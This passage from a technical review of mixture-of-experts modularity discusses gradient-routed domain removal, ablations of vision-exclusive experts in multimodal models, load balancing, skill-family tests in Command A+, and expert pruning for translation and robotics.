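The bigger difference appeared when half of the training data had no labels. Filtering and LoRA have to treat unlabelled virology text as general text, so the shared weights learn it. Both scored 0.85 on domains that were supposed to be missing, while GRAM scored 0.60. GRAM runs and updates every part of the model on unlabelled text, and Roland and colleagues think that a module which already handles a domain absorbs most of what the model newly learns about that domain. They haven't tested this explanation directly.

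Of the papers in this group, GRAM offers the best evidence that modules can be both selectively necessary and sufficient. Removing a module hurts performance in its own domain and largely spares the others, and a module works with just the core, without the other modules. However, this evidence is limited to prediction error and doesn't show whether someone can complete a task.

The experiments are also small, with models of at most 5 billion parameters and only one training run at each size from 2 billion up. Measured against an ordinary model, the gap between retained and removed domains widens as models grow, but larger models still get better at the removed domains in absolute terms. Roland and colleagues describe the work as preliminary and say that Anthropic, where two of them work, has not applied it to its production models. They also expect clean separation to fail where a dangerous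 ability overlaps heavily with a useful one.

### Whether the structure lasts

Before releasing a pre-trained model, developers usually train it to follow instructions. Roland and colleagues don't know whether this would reinforce or erode GRAM's divisions. Ticinovic and Han (2026) give a reason for concern in *Expert Collapse and Compositional Failure in Simple Multimodal MoE*. They built a small model with one vision expert and one text expert, and forced the two to specialise by training them on single-modality data. Then they fine-tuned the model with an ordinary multimodal loss and checked whether the specialisation survived.

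The second stage produced specialised experts, but only at the level of whole objects. The vision side could represent a car but didn't reliably connect the car with its colour. This structure disappeared during multimodal fine-tuning, and the model's representations then grouped by modality, no longer by concept. Ticinovic and Han attribute the loss to experts collapsing within layers.

A workshop study with two experts doesn't show what would happen in a layer with 128. But the mechanism is plausible at any size, because once the constraint is removed, nothing in the loss preserves what it produced. EMO and GRAM apply their constraints throughout pre-training, and developers who want to keep the modules might have to apply them during later training as well.

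### What a multimodal EMO would have to decide

The results for EMO, FlexOlmo and GRAM all come from text. The pool formula doesn't exclude images, but applying it to them would require several choices that don't arise with text alone.

One question is how to average the router's probabilities over a document. In the two sets of image questions that Bo and colleagues used to measure communication between devices, the prompts held about four image tokens per text token in one set and about two in the other. At four to one, a plain average would give the text only a fifth of the weight. An expert with a probability of 4% on every text token and zero on every image token would average 0.8%, about what each expert would get if the router spread its probability evenly over 127 experts. That expert could easily be left out of the pool, and the text tokens would then have to use experts chosen for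 the image.

Designers could avoid this by weighting the two modalities equally, or by giving each document one pool for its images and another for its text. Separate pools would protect the text better, but they would impose a division by modality that the model might not have learned on its own. Zheng and colleagues describe existing models that take each approach. Some send each modality to its own experts after shared attention, while ERNIE 5.0 uses one router for all modalities. Load balancing raises the same issue, since LIMoE showed that a router can balance traffic overall while sending all the text to one expert.

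The meaning of "document" is also less clear. The words and photographs on a web page share a subject, but a photograph with a six-word caption has much less text to indicate what it is about, and an hour of video may cover many subjects. Most multimodal models start from a finished language model, so designers would have to choose whether to add pools before or after the images. The late-pool experiment suggests that either could work, but only for text.

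The hardest choice is what the pools should separate. Sharing a pool across a document groups whatever tends to occur in the same document, which for text is mostly subject matter. But medical scans, street scenes and scanned contracts all involve reading text in an image, so document pools would tend to spread that skill over many groups of experts or leave it to the shared group. To give the skill its own group, designers would need to pool tokens by task, and document boundaries don't mark where tasks begin and end.

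## Do models need the experts they use for images?

The routing surveys found hundreds of experts that process image tokens and almost no text, but none of them disabled these experts to see what the model would lose. Ge, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Lit Up but Not Needed*, ran that test on Qwen3-VL, Kimi-VL and Gemma-4, and found that disabling vision-exclusive experts had little effect on any of the three models' performance. If the result holds up, these experts are not ready-made vision modules, even though they process almost no text.

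### Which experts count as vision-exclusive

One way to find image experts is to compute each expert's raw text share, the fraction of its traffic that comes from text. This share depends on how much of the input is text. A single picture can take up 1,280 tokens in Qwen3-VL, and in the team's questions about images, image tokens outnumbered text tokens 18 to 1. If the router makes 18,000 selections for image tokens and 1,000 for text tokens, an expert that gets 1% of each receives 180 image selections and 10 text selections. Its raw text share is 10/190, or about 5%, so it looks like an image specialist even though it has no preference for either kind of token. On these data, 60% of Qwen3-VL's experts had a raw text share below 5%.

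The correction is to compare rates instead of counts. Let $P(e \mid \text{text})$ be the fraction of a layer's text selections that go to expert $e$, and $P(e \mid \text{image})$ the same for images. The balanced text share is

$$b_e = \frac{P(e \mid \text{text})}{P(e \mid \text{image}) + P(e \mid \text{text})}.$$

The expert in the example gets 0.01/(0.01 + 0.01), or 50%, as it should. This share, $b_e$, is a rescaled version of Tong and colleagues' specialisation score, $S = 2b_e - 1$. Marsili and colleagues used the raw share, but they sampled equal numbers of image and text tokens, so their counts don't have this distortion.

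With the correction, 983 of Qwen3-VL's 6,144 experts have a text share of at most 5%, and 89 have a text share of at least 95%. Kimi-VL also has more experts in the low group (208) than in the high group (9), while Gemma-4 has fewer in the low group (292) than in the high group (521).

For the removal experiments, Ge and colleagues called an expert vision-exclusive if its share of image selections was more than ten times its share of text selections and also exceeded $1/E$, the share that each of a layer's $E$ experts would get if the router spread image tokens evenly. In Qwen3-VL, 727 experts qualify, or 11.8% of the total. They receive 24.8% of all image selections and 0.6% of the text selections in the same prompts.

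### Removing them

There are two ways to remove an expert. Re-routing sets its score to minus infinity before the router picks the top $k$, so the token goes to the next-best expert. Zeroing keeps the router's choice but discards the expert's output. The token from the first section has scores of 2, 1, 0 and −1 for four experts, and the layer runs two of them. If we remove expert 1 by re-routing, experts 2 and 3 process the token, but if we zero it, only expert 2 contributes. Re-routing therefore tests whether other experts can take over, while zeroing tests whether the model needs the contribution at all.

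Accuracy may also fall because many experts were removed, regardless of which ones. To control for this, the team removed random sets of experts from outside the vision-exclusive set, matching the number removed in each layer.

The five main tests have 120 questions each. POPE has questions about whether an object is in a photo, and MMVP uses pairs of pictures that a common vision encoder confuses. V\* and ZoomBench cover small details, and TextVQA covers writing in photos. The table shows the average change in accuracy over the five tests, in percentage points, when the experts are re-routed.

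| Model | Vision-exclusive experts | Share of all experts | Change without them | Change without a random set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL | 727 | 11.8% | −0.8 | −2.4 |
| Kimi-VL | 144 | 8.7% | +1.8 | +0.2 |
| Gemma-4 | 123 | 3.2% | −1.0 | −1.0 |

Three harder tests with high-resolution images gave similar results for Qwen3-VL, as did zeroing. The model also predicted human-written captions almost as well as before. In a separate run, the team removed the 462 experts with the lowest raw text share, matching the number that Marsili and colleagues had found at the image peak. No test score changed by more than 2 points.

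The tests are too small to show that the true effect is zero. Each question is worth 0.8 points, and removing experts makes some wrong answers right and some right answers wrong. If a removal changes the outcome on 10% of the questions, the 95% margin of error is about 5.7 points for a single test and 2.5 points for the average of five. The tests could therefore have missed a real loss of two or three points in Qwen3-VL, but not a loss of twenty.

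Gains on some tests can also cancel out losses on others in an average. Gemma-4 lost 5.8 points on both MMVP and V\*, but gained 4.2 on ZoomBench and 2.5 on TextVQA. Only the MMVP change was statistically distinguishable from zero, and with eight image tests there is roughly a one-in-three chance that at least one would appear so by luck alone. Gemma-4's vision-exclusive experts may help a little with fine visual distinctions, but these results are not enough to tell.

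In Qwen3-VL, removing random sets of experts did more damage than removing the vision-exclusive experts. But a random set includes many experts that text uses, so removing it disrupts the processing of the question and the answer as well as the picture. The random sets are a good control for the number of experts removed, but not for where in the input the model used them.

### The same image traffic, a different cost

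A comparison within Qwen3-VL shows that the amount of image traffic an expert handles is a poor guide to whether the model needs it. The comparison covers the 16 experts in each layer that receive the most image tokens, 768 in all. Of these, 344 are vision-exclusive and 424 are dual-use, meaning that they are also used for text. The two groups handle nearly the same amount of image traffic.

| Group removed | Share of image selections | Average change over eight image tests |
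|---|---|---|
| 344 vision-exclusive experts | 16.5% | −0.7 |
| 424 dual-use experts | 17.7% | −31.5 |

Someone who looked only at the second row might conclude that the dual-use experts are the real vision module. To find out, Ge and colleagues restricted the removal to certain positions in the input. A multimodal model runs the same experts on the patches of the image, on the words of the question and on the answer as it writes it, and an ordinary ablation removes an expert from all three. In the restricted version, the router's score for expert $e$ in layer $l$ at position $p$ becomes

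$$\tilde h_{l,e}(p) = \begin{cases} -\infty & \text{if } e \text{ is in the removed set and } p \text{ is in the chosen scope,} \\ h_{l,e}(p) & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases}$$

where the scope is either all image positions or all text positions. Generated words count as text.

Removing the 424 dual-use experts only at image positions lowered accuracy by 1.0 point. Removing them only at text positions lowered it by 30.0 points, nearly as much as removing them at all positions. It also lowered accuracy by 22 points on ARC-Easy, a set of science questions without pictures. The model therefore needs these experts to process text, including questions about pictures, so they aren't a vision module either.

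Even among the experts that text uses, traffic is a poor guide to which ones the model needs. Removing the 768 experts with the most text traffic lowered the average score on POPE, MMVP, V\* and ZoomBench by 21 points, while removing the 424 dual-use experts lowered it by 31. The paper doesn't explain why the smaller set matters more.

The contrast is also much weaker in the other two models. Removing the corresponding dual-use experts everywhere lowered scores over the five main tests by 2.8 points in Kimi-VL and 13.5 in Gemma-4. In Gemma-4, removing them only at image positions caused about half of that loss.

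### Silencing every expert at image positions

Even if no particular expert matters at image positions, the model might still need some expert there. To test this, the most drastic experiment zeroes every routed expert at every image position. The table shows the change in accuracy over the five main tests, with TextVQA shown separately because it behaves differently. It also shows the result of zeroing every routed expert at text positions.

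| Model | Image positions, five tests | Image positions, without TextVQA | Image positions, TextVQA only | Text positions, five tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL | −3.0 | −0.8 | −11.7 | −45.0 |
| Kimi-VL | −2.0 | +1.7 | −16.7 | −37.2 |
| Gemma-4 | −25.5 | −18.1 | −55.0 | −37.0 |

In Qwen3-VL and Kimi-VL, zeroing the routed experts at image positions causes almost no loss except on reading. The result is more striking in Qwen3-VL, which has no shared experts, so zeroing removes the entire feed-forward step at those positions. The image can then affect the answer only through the vectors the vision encoder has already produced and through attention. Kimi-VL keeps its two shared experts and an ordinary first layer.

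The losses in the last column deserve less weight than their size suggests. Removing the experts at text positions breaks Qwen3-VL, which then scores 50.8% on POPE's yes-or-no questions and 26% on ARC-Easy, about what guessing would give. The losses of 45, 37 and 37 therefore mostly reflect how far each model had been above guessing. Text positions should also matter more because the model has to produce its answer there. The small loss at image positions is the informative result.

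### Reading is the exception

All three models need experts at image positions to read text in pictures. Qwen3-VL also lost 11.7 points of accuracy on MME-RealWorld-Lite, which includes text in images.

An independent study, *Don't Skip the Baseline* (Steimle, Elsken and colleagues, 2026), supports this with much larger tests. To reduce the compute needed for inference, the study varied how many experts Qwen3-VL runs on each image token but kept the usual eight for text. It used six benchmarks with about 19,000 questions in total, most of which involve reading documents, charts or signs. Performance relative to the full model fell as follows.

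| Experts per image token | Relative loss |
|---|---|
| 2 | under 1.8% |
| 1 | 4.1% |
| 0 | 19.1% |

When image tokens use no experts, scores fall by much more than the 3 points in the previous table, as we would expect from benchmarks that depend so heavily on reading. The score barely dropped on the perception part of MME, a more general visual test. Using one expert per image token recovers most of the loss. Reading evidently requires only a little feed-forward computation on the image.

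Other experts seem able to do the work of the vision-exclusive ones, since removing all 727 slightly improved Qwen3-VL's written answers on TextVQA, from 83.3% to 83.9%. Ge and colleagues argue that any expert can replace any other at image positions. When they re-routed image tokens away from the 32 busiest image experts in each layer, which carry half of the image traffic, the average over the five main tests fell by only 0.7 points. That average excludes MME-RealWorld-Lite, where the score fell by 7.5 points, or nine questions out of 120. This drop may be noise, but it is a reason not to treat the experts as fully interchangeable for reading.

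### Why image tokens need so little

*MoDES* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) offers a geometric reason. It found that the feed-forward step in Kimi-VL changes image tokens' vectors less than text tokens' vectors. Image vectors lie closer to perpendicular to the feed-forward weights, so multiplying the two gives smaller results. The paper's method for skipping experts uses this difference, and it kept 97% of Qwen3-VL's original performance while removing 88% of the expert computation. When Steimle and colleagues set the method to skip 85% of the experts and ran it on arithmetic problems with no images, it still used 7.96 of the 8 experts, which shows that practically all the skipping had been happening at image tokens.

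The vision-exclusive experts still produce outputs of ordinary size, about 17.5% as long as their inputs, compared with 19.1% for dual-use experts and an average of 16.4% for all experts. They also receive informative parts of the image. On V\*, patches showing the object the question was about went to them at 2.7 times the uniform rate, and background patches at 2.3 times. An expert can evidently receive useful input and produce an output of ordinary size without the answer depending on it.

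The same pattern appears outside experts. *Attend, Transform, or Silence* (2026) reports that the vectors of image tokens can change substantially in late layers with little effect on the final answer. *What Do Visual Tokens Really Encode?* (2026) found that general reasoning is largely preserved when image tokens skip either attention or the feed-forward step, but scores on vision-centred tests clearly drop, especially without attention. The paper suggests that the vision encoder has already captured most of the relations between patches, which would explain why the language model needs to do little further processing.

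*Look Less, Reason More* (2026) disagrees, arguing that in deep layers attention between image tokens is redundant but the feed-forward step remains essential, because it keeps the image vectors aligned with the language model's changing representations. Qwen3-VL's results are hard to reconcile with that claim, but Gemma-4's fit it fairly well. *AdaVSkip* (2026) found that the amount of skippable computation varies considerably between inputs, so a few kinds of picture could depend heavily on the experts even though the average loss is 3 points. Pictures containing text that the model must read are one such kind, and there may be others that these tests don't cover.

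### How load balancing fills experts with images

The model doesn't seem to need these experts for images, yet the router sends them many image tokens. Ge and colleagues attribute this to load balancing, which requires even experts that text rarely uses to get a share of the tokens. Moving image tokens to these experts does the least harm, since it hardly matters which expert processes them.

Wu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Relax Within, Balance Across*, give the arithmetic. If a fraction $a$ of the tokens are image tokens, an expert's total load is

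$$q = a\, q^{I} + (1-a)\, q^{T},$$

where $q^I$ and $q^T$ are its shares of the image and text traffic. Ordinary balancing considers only $q$. Suppose there are four experts, so each should carry 25%, and 80% of the tokens come from images. If text gives one expert 45% of its traffic, images must give it 20%, because 0.8 × 20 + 0.2 × 45 = 25. If text gives another expert only 5%, images must give it 30%. Perfect balance thus turns any preference of the text tokens into an opposite preference of the image tokens, whether or not the experts differ in what they can do with an image.

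The formula also shows how heavily images can use an expert. If text never uses the expert, balance requires $q^I = 1/(aN)$ in a layer of $N$ experts, which is $1/a$ times the uniform share. The vision-exclusive experts in Qwen3-VL get 2.1 times the uniform share, roughly what we would expect if a little under half of the training tokens were image tokens. The mechanism therefore doesn't require image tokens to outnumber text tokens during training, although they do in the test questions.

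Wu and colleagues studied a small model made by splitting each feed-forward network of a dense Qwen model into four experts. The correlation between the experts' image and text loads was −0.949. It would be −1 if every expert had the same total load. They then trained the model with a separate balancing loss for each modality. The gap between the two load profiles, which can range from 0 to 2, fell from 0.798 to 0.137, while the average score on six benchmarks stayed about the same (65.8 before, 66.1 after). A model of this kind evidently doesn't need to send images and text to very different experts to do well. But the new loss pushes both modalities towards even use of the experts, so it would shrink the gap whatever had caused it.

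### Testing the explanation

Ge and colleagues ran two experiments on balancing. In the first, they continued training Qwen3-VL on text alone for 1,200 steps to see whether text would take over the experts left idle without images. The idea comes from blind people, whose visual cortex can take on other functions. The training runs differed only in their balancing.

| Balancing during text-only training | Text selections that go to the vision-exclusive experts |
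|---|---|
| None | 3.1% |
| Balancing loss, strength 0.01 | 3.6% |
| Balancing loss, strength 0.1 | 4.5% |
| Learned bias, step 0.001 | 11.3% |
| Even use of all experts, for comparison | 11.8% |

The figure before training was 2.7%, so the vision-exclusive experts received little text until the bias sent it there. Freezing these experts during training didn't change the takeover, so it came from the router redirecting tokens rather than the experts adapting to text. The takeover didn't improve text prediction, which was slightly worse with the bias active. Accuracy on image questions stayed within a few questions of its earlier level. After 400 more training steps on captions, nearly every version matched one that had skipped the text-only stage.

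This shows that balancing can control which modality uses these experts, and that the model's abilities hardly depend on it. It is weaker evidence of how the experts became vision-exclusive. The training covered about 20 million tokens, a tiny fraction of pre-training. Each image test had only 40 questions, so one question was worth 2.5 points.

Kimi-VL allows a more direct test because it balances its experts with a learned bias that still affects routing after training. Setting this bias to zero reduced the number of vision-exclusive experts from 144 to 53 and raised the share of image selections handled by the eight busiest image experts in each layer from 27% to 54%. No test score changed by more than 5 points, which is within the noise.

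Some of the experts that dropped out as the vision-exclusive count fell from 144 to 53 probably still preferred images to text but received too few image tokens to qualify. To count as vision-exclusive, an expert must receive more than the uniform share of image tokens, which is 1.56% in a layer of 64 experts. With the bias, the 56 experts outside the top eight share 73% of image tokens, an average of 1.30% each, so many of them can pass the threshold. Without it, they share 46%, an average of 0.82% each, and far fewer can pass. The distribution of balanced text shares without the bias would show how many experts dropped out for this reason.

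The weights were also trained with the bias on, so turning it off afterwards can't show what Kimi-VL would have learned without it. The experiment does support the narrower claim that balancing keeps many of these experts in use for images. Whether balancing also created their preference for images is less certain, and the 53 that remain suggest that it isn't the only cause. Separate weights for text and images may still help early in training, as Tong and colleagues found, even if the finished model can do without the separation.

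### The Gemma-4 puzzle

Ge and colleagues describe the experts at image positions as degenerate, a term from biology for different parts that can do the same job. The term fits Gemma-4 better than the other two models. Gemma-4 loses 25.5 points without any routed experts at image positions but only 0.8 without the vision-exclusive ones, so other routed experts can largely replace the vision-exclusive ones. In Qwen3-VL, the routed experts at image positions contribute little except in reading, so there is little to replace. Removing one group can cause a small loss in either situation, and the two can be distinguished only by removing all the routed experts.

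Nobody knows why Gemma-4 differs. It should have been the most robust of the three, because each of its layers has a dense feed-forward network that keeps running when experts are silenced. Its narrow image routing can't be the explanation. In each layer, 16 of the 128 experts handle 73% of the selections for images, but Kimi-VL without its bias routes images about as narrowly and loses only 3.8 points.

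The number of image tokens may matter. In the experiments, Gemma-4 received at most 280 tokens per image, compared with 1,280 for Qwen3-VL and 1,024 for Kimi-VL. With fewer tokens, each represents a larger part of the picture, and the model may need more computation to extract what it needs. This is a guess, but it would be easy to test. According to the *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026), Gemma-4's vision encoder can produce up to 1,120 tokens, so someone could repeat the experiment at that setting, or limit Qwen3-VL to 280.

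### Modality experts as modules

In both of the invented networks in the first section, removing a group lowered the score on that group's own skill by at least 33 points. By contrast, removing the vision-exclusive experts has no large effect on anything in these tests, even though their use is very clearly specialised. They therefore fail the test of selective necessity, and I see no good reason left to call them modules in Qwen3-VL or Kimi-VL. The case against calling them modules is weaker for Gemma-4, but its vision-exclusive experts fail the same test.

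Whether the vision-exclusive experts are sufficient on their own is still an open question. Even if the model can replace a group of experts, that group might be able to do the job alone. In Gemma-4, silencing all the other experts at image positions could test this. In Qwen3-VL, the same test would reveal little except on reading tasks, because on other tasks the model performs almost as well with no experts at image positions.

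The routing surveys correctly identified where image tokens go, and their findings may still be useful. Fine-tuning the experts that Marsili and colleagues selected worked well, but it could have done so even if the original model didn't depend on them. Engineers can also remove experts to make a model smaller. Ge and colleagues removed the 727 vision-exclusive experts of Qwen3-VL together with the 727 least-used ones, almost a quarter of the total, and no test score fell by more than 5 points. Removing a random quarter lowered the score on V\* by 11.6 points. But if removing an expert has no consequence, studying it is unlikely to reveal much about how the model processes images.

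All three models answer in text and receive their images from a separate vision encoder. A model that generates images has to produce visual content at image positions, and a model without a separate encoder has to do all its visual processing in the layers that contain the experts. Either kind of model might depend far more on its vision experts, but nobody has yet run these ablations on one.

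## Is a separable group of experts a separable skill?

Removing the vision-exclusive experts did little harm, but Ge and colleagues had grouped those experts by the tokens they receive, and processing images involves several abilities. Experts grouped by what a task requires might behave more like modules. To test this, a researcher would first have to decide what counts as one skill.

### Languages, subjects and operations

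We can divide a model's behaviour by language, subject or operation, and these divisions overlap. An Arabic word problem about diluting an acid involves Arabic, chemistry and arithmetic. If a model fails on it after losing some experts, we can't tell from that failure alone which of the three it has lost.

*RA-MoE* (2026) compared the middle-layer experts that a model uses for school arithmetic in English, Chinese and Spanish. The sets for the same task in different languages overlapped about 8.4 times as much as the sets for different tasks. *Multilingual Routing in Mixture-of-Experts* (Bandarkar, Yang and colleagues, 2025) found a similar pattern in several language models. Text in other languages is routed differently from English mainly in the first and last layers, while mathematical and medical text is routed differently from general text mainly in the middle layers. These results suggest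 that a model could have separate experts for Arabic and for arithmetic without having any specifically for arithmetic in Arabic.

Bandarkar and colleagues also report that no expert specialises both in non-English languages and in mathematics or medicine. However, the threshold for specialising is high, so few experts pass it. For one experiment, they selected 22 mathematics experts from the 3,584 in the middle layers of Qwen3-30B-A3B. There would have to be about 160 multilingual experts in those layers before we'd expect even one to be on both lists by chance. The lack of overlap would therefore be unsurprising even if the two kinds of specialisation were unrelated.

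Shared operations cause a deeper problem. Imagine a network with one group of experts for understanding a question, one for arithmetic and one for recalling facts. Mathematics needs the first two groups, and general knowledge needs the first and third. A researcher who removes the experts that are most active on mathematics will remove the first two groups, and general knowledge will collapse as well. The standard of selective necessity correctly implies that this network has no mathematics module. But the network is still perfectly modular, because each group performs one operation, and mathematics uses two of them.

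A failed test can therefore mean either that the experts are entangled or that the researcher chose a category the model doesn't use. One way to investigate is to remove the parts that matter for one task and test the model on another, as *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) does with neurons. If performance on the second task drops, the two tasks probably share some steps.

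### Six families in Command A+

*How Modular Is a Frontier Mixture-of-Experts?* (Salomone, Gandhi and Asaria, June 2026) reports the strictest test of skill modules so far. The test used Command A+, a Cohere model with 218 billion parameters, 25 billion of which are active on each token. Each layer has 128 routed experts and one shared expert, and each token uses eight of the routed ones.

They defined six families of 16 experts, one each for mathematics, code, general reasoning, Arabic, Chinese and Spanish. Each family contains the experts whose use stands out most on that kind of text. They fixed the families and the criteria before removing anything, so the results couldn't influence either. They then removed one family at a time by re-routing and measured how much the model's prediction error rose, in nats. A rise of $\Delta$ nats multiplies perplexity by $e^{\Delta}$.

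A family counts as a module if it meets two conditions. Removing it must do more damage to its own kind of text than removing 16 random experts does. The limit here is the average over about ten random sets plus two standard deviations. The damage elsewhere must also be small by comparison:

$$\frac{\text{largest side effect}}{\text{intended effect}} \le \frac{1}{3}.$$

The table gives the results in nats, with 95% intervals for the intended effects. The languages were scored on Wikipedia text.

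| Family | Intended effect | Limit from random sets | Largest side effect | Ratio | Basic rule | Strict rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 1.80 (1.73–1.86) | 0.64 | 0.43 (English) | 0.24 | Pass | Pass |
| Spanish | 1.29 (1.23–1.36) | 0.58 | 0.43 (Arabic) | 0.33 | Pass | Fail |
| Chinese | 0.63 (0.59–0.67) | 0.42 | 0.37 (English) | 0.59 | Fail | Fail |
| Mathematics | 0.37 (0.33–0.41) | 0.15 | 0.08 (general) | 0.22 | Pass | Fail |
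| Code | 0.49 (0.39–0.61) | 0.08 | 0.17 (mathematics) | 0.35 | Fail | Fail |
| General reasoning | 0.10 (0.05–0.16) | 0.19 | – | – | Fail | Fail |

Arabic passes easily, since a third of 1.80 is 0.60 and the largest side effect is 0.43. Removing the family raises the model's perplexity on Arabic from 8.2 to 49. Spanish passes by only 0.002 before rounding, since a third of 1.29 is 0.43. Code misses by 0.009. The basic rule therefore admits three families, but a tiny change in the measurements could make it two or four.

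The strict rule allows for sampling error by comparing the top of the interval for the side effect with a third of the bottom of the interval for the intended effect. For Spanish, a third of 1.23 is 0.41, which is below the side effect of 0.43. For mathematics, a third of 0.33 is 0.11 and the side effect is 0.08, so the family must have failed because the interval around 0.08 is too wide. It might pass with a larger test. A family that fails the strict rule may still be a module, but the evidence for that is inadequate.

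Salomone and colleagues ran these tests on a compressed version of the model that stores its expert weights in four bits. With the uncompressed model, Arabic was again the only family to pass the strict rule, and its intended effect was almost the same, at 1.81. Spanish went from narrowly passing the basic rule to narrowly failing it.

### Three doubts about the failures

The rule counts every side effect as a sign of shared machinery, but removing any eighth of a model's routed experts will do some damage. Removing the Spanish family raised the error on Arabic by 0.43, which is below the upper limit of 0.64 for random sets, so removing 16 arbitrary experts could do as much harm. Removing the mathematics family harmed general reasoning by 0.08, which is also below the limit for random sets, 0.19. A fairer ratio would first subtract the average damage that random sets cause, but the paper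 gives only the upper limits.

The families may also be poorly chosen. Salomone and colleagues say, without specifying a layer, that the Spanish and Arabic families share experts 30 and 86, and they mask a family's experts at every layer. Each family therefore seems to consist of the same 16 expert numbers throughout the network. But the numbering is arbitrary, so expert 30 in one layer has no particular connection to expert 30 in the next. Masking a family chosen separately for each layer might damage its own skill more and other skills less.

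A third doubt about Arabic's success is that the side effects in the table compare languages only with other languages, and capabilities only with other capabilities. The Arabic family is clearly much more important for Arabic than for English, Spanish or Chinese, but these figures don't show whether the model can still do mathematics without it.

Even with these doubts, Arabic is good evidence that an ordinary MoE model can have a group of experts that is selectively necessary for a recognisable ability. It is less clear why Arabic passes. Salomone and colleagues suggest that its distinctive script and vocabulary make it easy for a router to separate, whereas capabilities such as mathematics share computations. But Chinese also has a distinctive script, and it failed by a wide margin. Salomone and colleagues acknowledge that they can't say what makes Arabic special when only one family succeeded.

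### How the yardstick changes the verdict

The conclusions also depended on the text and the measure. On FLORES-200, a set of translated passages, removing the Spanish family affected Spanish but had little effect on the other languages. The effect on Arabic appeared on Wikipedia articles.

Mathematics looked separable when the measure was how well the model predicted the correct answer, if we ignore the intervals. When the model had to solve problems, removing the mathematics family lowered accuracy by 16 points on a mathematics test (four of 25 problems) and by 11 points on a sample of MMLU-Pro, which covers many subjects (about nine of 80 questions). The natural explanation is that both tests require reasoning in several steps and predicting a short answer doesn't, but both samples are small.

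Removing the code family, by contrast, made the model much worse at predicting the text of programming problems, raising its error by 1.29 nats, and raised its error on mathematical text by 0.62 nats. Yet the model solved as many of 60 programming problems as before. Sixty problems are too few to rule out a modest loss, but the results need not conflict, because predicting how a problem is worded and solving it are different abilities. The choice of measure is part of the definition of the skill, so anyone who reports a code module should say whether it is for predicting the text of problems or for solving them.

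To check their method, Salomone and colleagues ran it on Qwen3-30B-A3B, where Bandarkar and colleagues had reported separate experts for languages and tasks. On a scale from 0 to 1, the most-used experts for two languages overlapped by 0.60, and those for a language and a task by 0.19. The same overlaps for Command A+ are 0.49 and 0.40, so its routing separates languages from capabilities much less. The comparison is rough because the two models have different depths and the team used different texts.

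The Qwen3 result shows that the method can detect separation in routing. It provides little evidence about the ablation rule, since the reported figures compare only which experts the router uses. The team also did not test the rule on a network known to have no modules, which would have shown how often the rule finds a module by mistake.

### Whether routing identifies the experts that matter

Salomone and colleagues used routing statistics to choose their families of experts, as nearly everyone does. Engmann, Adriano and Giese (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, tested whether such statistics predict what happens when an expert is silenced. They used three text models, OLMoE, Qwen1.5-MoE and DeepSeek-V2-Lite, and four statistics averaged over a body of text. Two measure how often the router selects an expert and the average weight it assigns, and the other two measure the size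 and variability of the expert's output.

At each of 200 token positions, they ranked the active experts by one statistic. They silenced the top-ranked expert and measured how much worse the model predicted the next token, then did the same for the bottom-ranked expert. If the statistic is informative, silencing the top-ranked expert should usually do more harm. They repeated this for every statistic at five layers of each model, which gives 60 comparisons. The effect size, Cohen's $d$ (the average difference in harm divided by the standard deviation of the differences), stayed below 0.23 in every comparison, and none met their criteria for significance.

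The router's weight for an expert on the token being tested was a better predictor of the harm only in OLMoE's last layer, where the effect was significant ($d = 0.231$). It did not reliably predict the harm in the other two models.

Engmann and colleagues describe the signs of the 60 effects as inconsistent, as they would be if there were no effect. That description fits the two routing statistics, for which 18 of the 30 effects are positive, which is close to chance. It fits the two output statistics less well, because 26 of their 30 effects are positive. The comparisons aren't independent, so this is only weak evidence, but an expert's output probably carries a little information about the expert's importance. The average $d$ for output size is about 0.07, which is too small for the information to be of practical use.

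Redundancy explains most of the result. The team silenced experts cumulatively in six OLMoE layers. In each of the first five, removing seven of the eight active experts at a position raised the average loss by less than 0.09 nats. When almost any removal is harmless, no statistic can separate harmful removals from harmless ones. In the last layer, the average loss rose by 0.43 nats, mostly because of severe damage at a minority of positions.

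This seems to conflict with Command A+, where five of the six families that routing picked out mattered more for their own text than random sets did. Two differences reconcile the results. Engmann and colleagues silenced one expert at one position, and a group can be important even if its members can stand in for one another. Their statistics also measure an expert's use on general text, while the Command A+ families depend on how much its use rises on one kind of text. Total use seems to be a poor guide to importance. In Command A+, removing 32 of the most widely shared experts lowered the MMLU-Pro score by only about 11 points, the same as removing the 16 mathematics experts. The difference in use between two kinds of text is a better guide, at least for groups.

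### Translation with half the experts

Routing can also identify experts that are sufficient for a skill. In *Extracting Small Translation Specialists from LLMs by Aggressively Pruning Experts*, Martin, Bandarkar and Peng (2026) ran GPT-OSS-20B on translation, ranked its experts by total router weight, and deleted the lowest-ranked ones. They kept more experts in the layers where routing differs most between languages. Deleting half of all experts, without retraining, lowered the average score from 0.942 to 0.930 on a scale from 0 to 1. Deleting 69% lowered it to 0.859.

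The choice of experts mattered, since deleting random ones did much more damage and deleting the highest-ranked ones did even more. The team chose the experts using German, Japanese, Bengali and Egyptian Arabic, but the selection also worked for Russian, Spanish and Mandarin, so the surviving experts are evidently not limited to particular language pairs.

Martin and colleagues tested only translation, so their result doesn't show whether the surviving experts form a translation module. They think these experts also help the model to follow instructions, format its output and stop when it has finished. All tasks need these functions, so the same experts might do well at summarising or arithmetic. Half of a model is also a lot to keep. Cui and colleagues deleted half the routed experts from their retrieval model and lost less than a point on a wide range of inputs, and EMO, which is trained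 for this, can work with far smaller subsets. The translation result therefore supports the claim that the surviving experts are sufficient for translation, but it doesn't test whether removing them would harm translation more than other tasks.

### Approach, carry, release

The most intuitive examples of skill experts come from robots. In *Emergent Compositional Skills in Mixture-of-Experts VLAs*, Shah, Jhaveri and colleagues (2026) studied vision-language-action models, which take camera images and a written instruction and output movements. They added 16 experts, each a small set of extra weights on a shared network, to the part of the model that generates movements. They trained the model only to imitate demonstrations, with the usual load-balancing term and no skill labels.

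In videos of simulated household tasks, one expert was active while the robot carried an object to its destination, another while it let go and drew back, and a third while it approached and grasped objects with thin handles. The first expert was active whether the robot was moving a coffee pot to a stove or a mug into a microwave. Other experts were active in only one or two tasks, and the router hardly used six of the sixteen.

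The router could produce pictures like these by sending each phase to a different expert, even if all the experts could do the same things. Shah and colleagues therefore overrode the router and selected other experts at the same moment. In two such cases, one expert moved the arm away from a mug and two others grasped it. In another trial, after the gripper had missed an object, selecting the grasping expert again led to a successful grasp. The experts produce different movements, so the router isn't responsible for the whole pattern.

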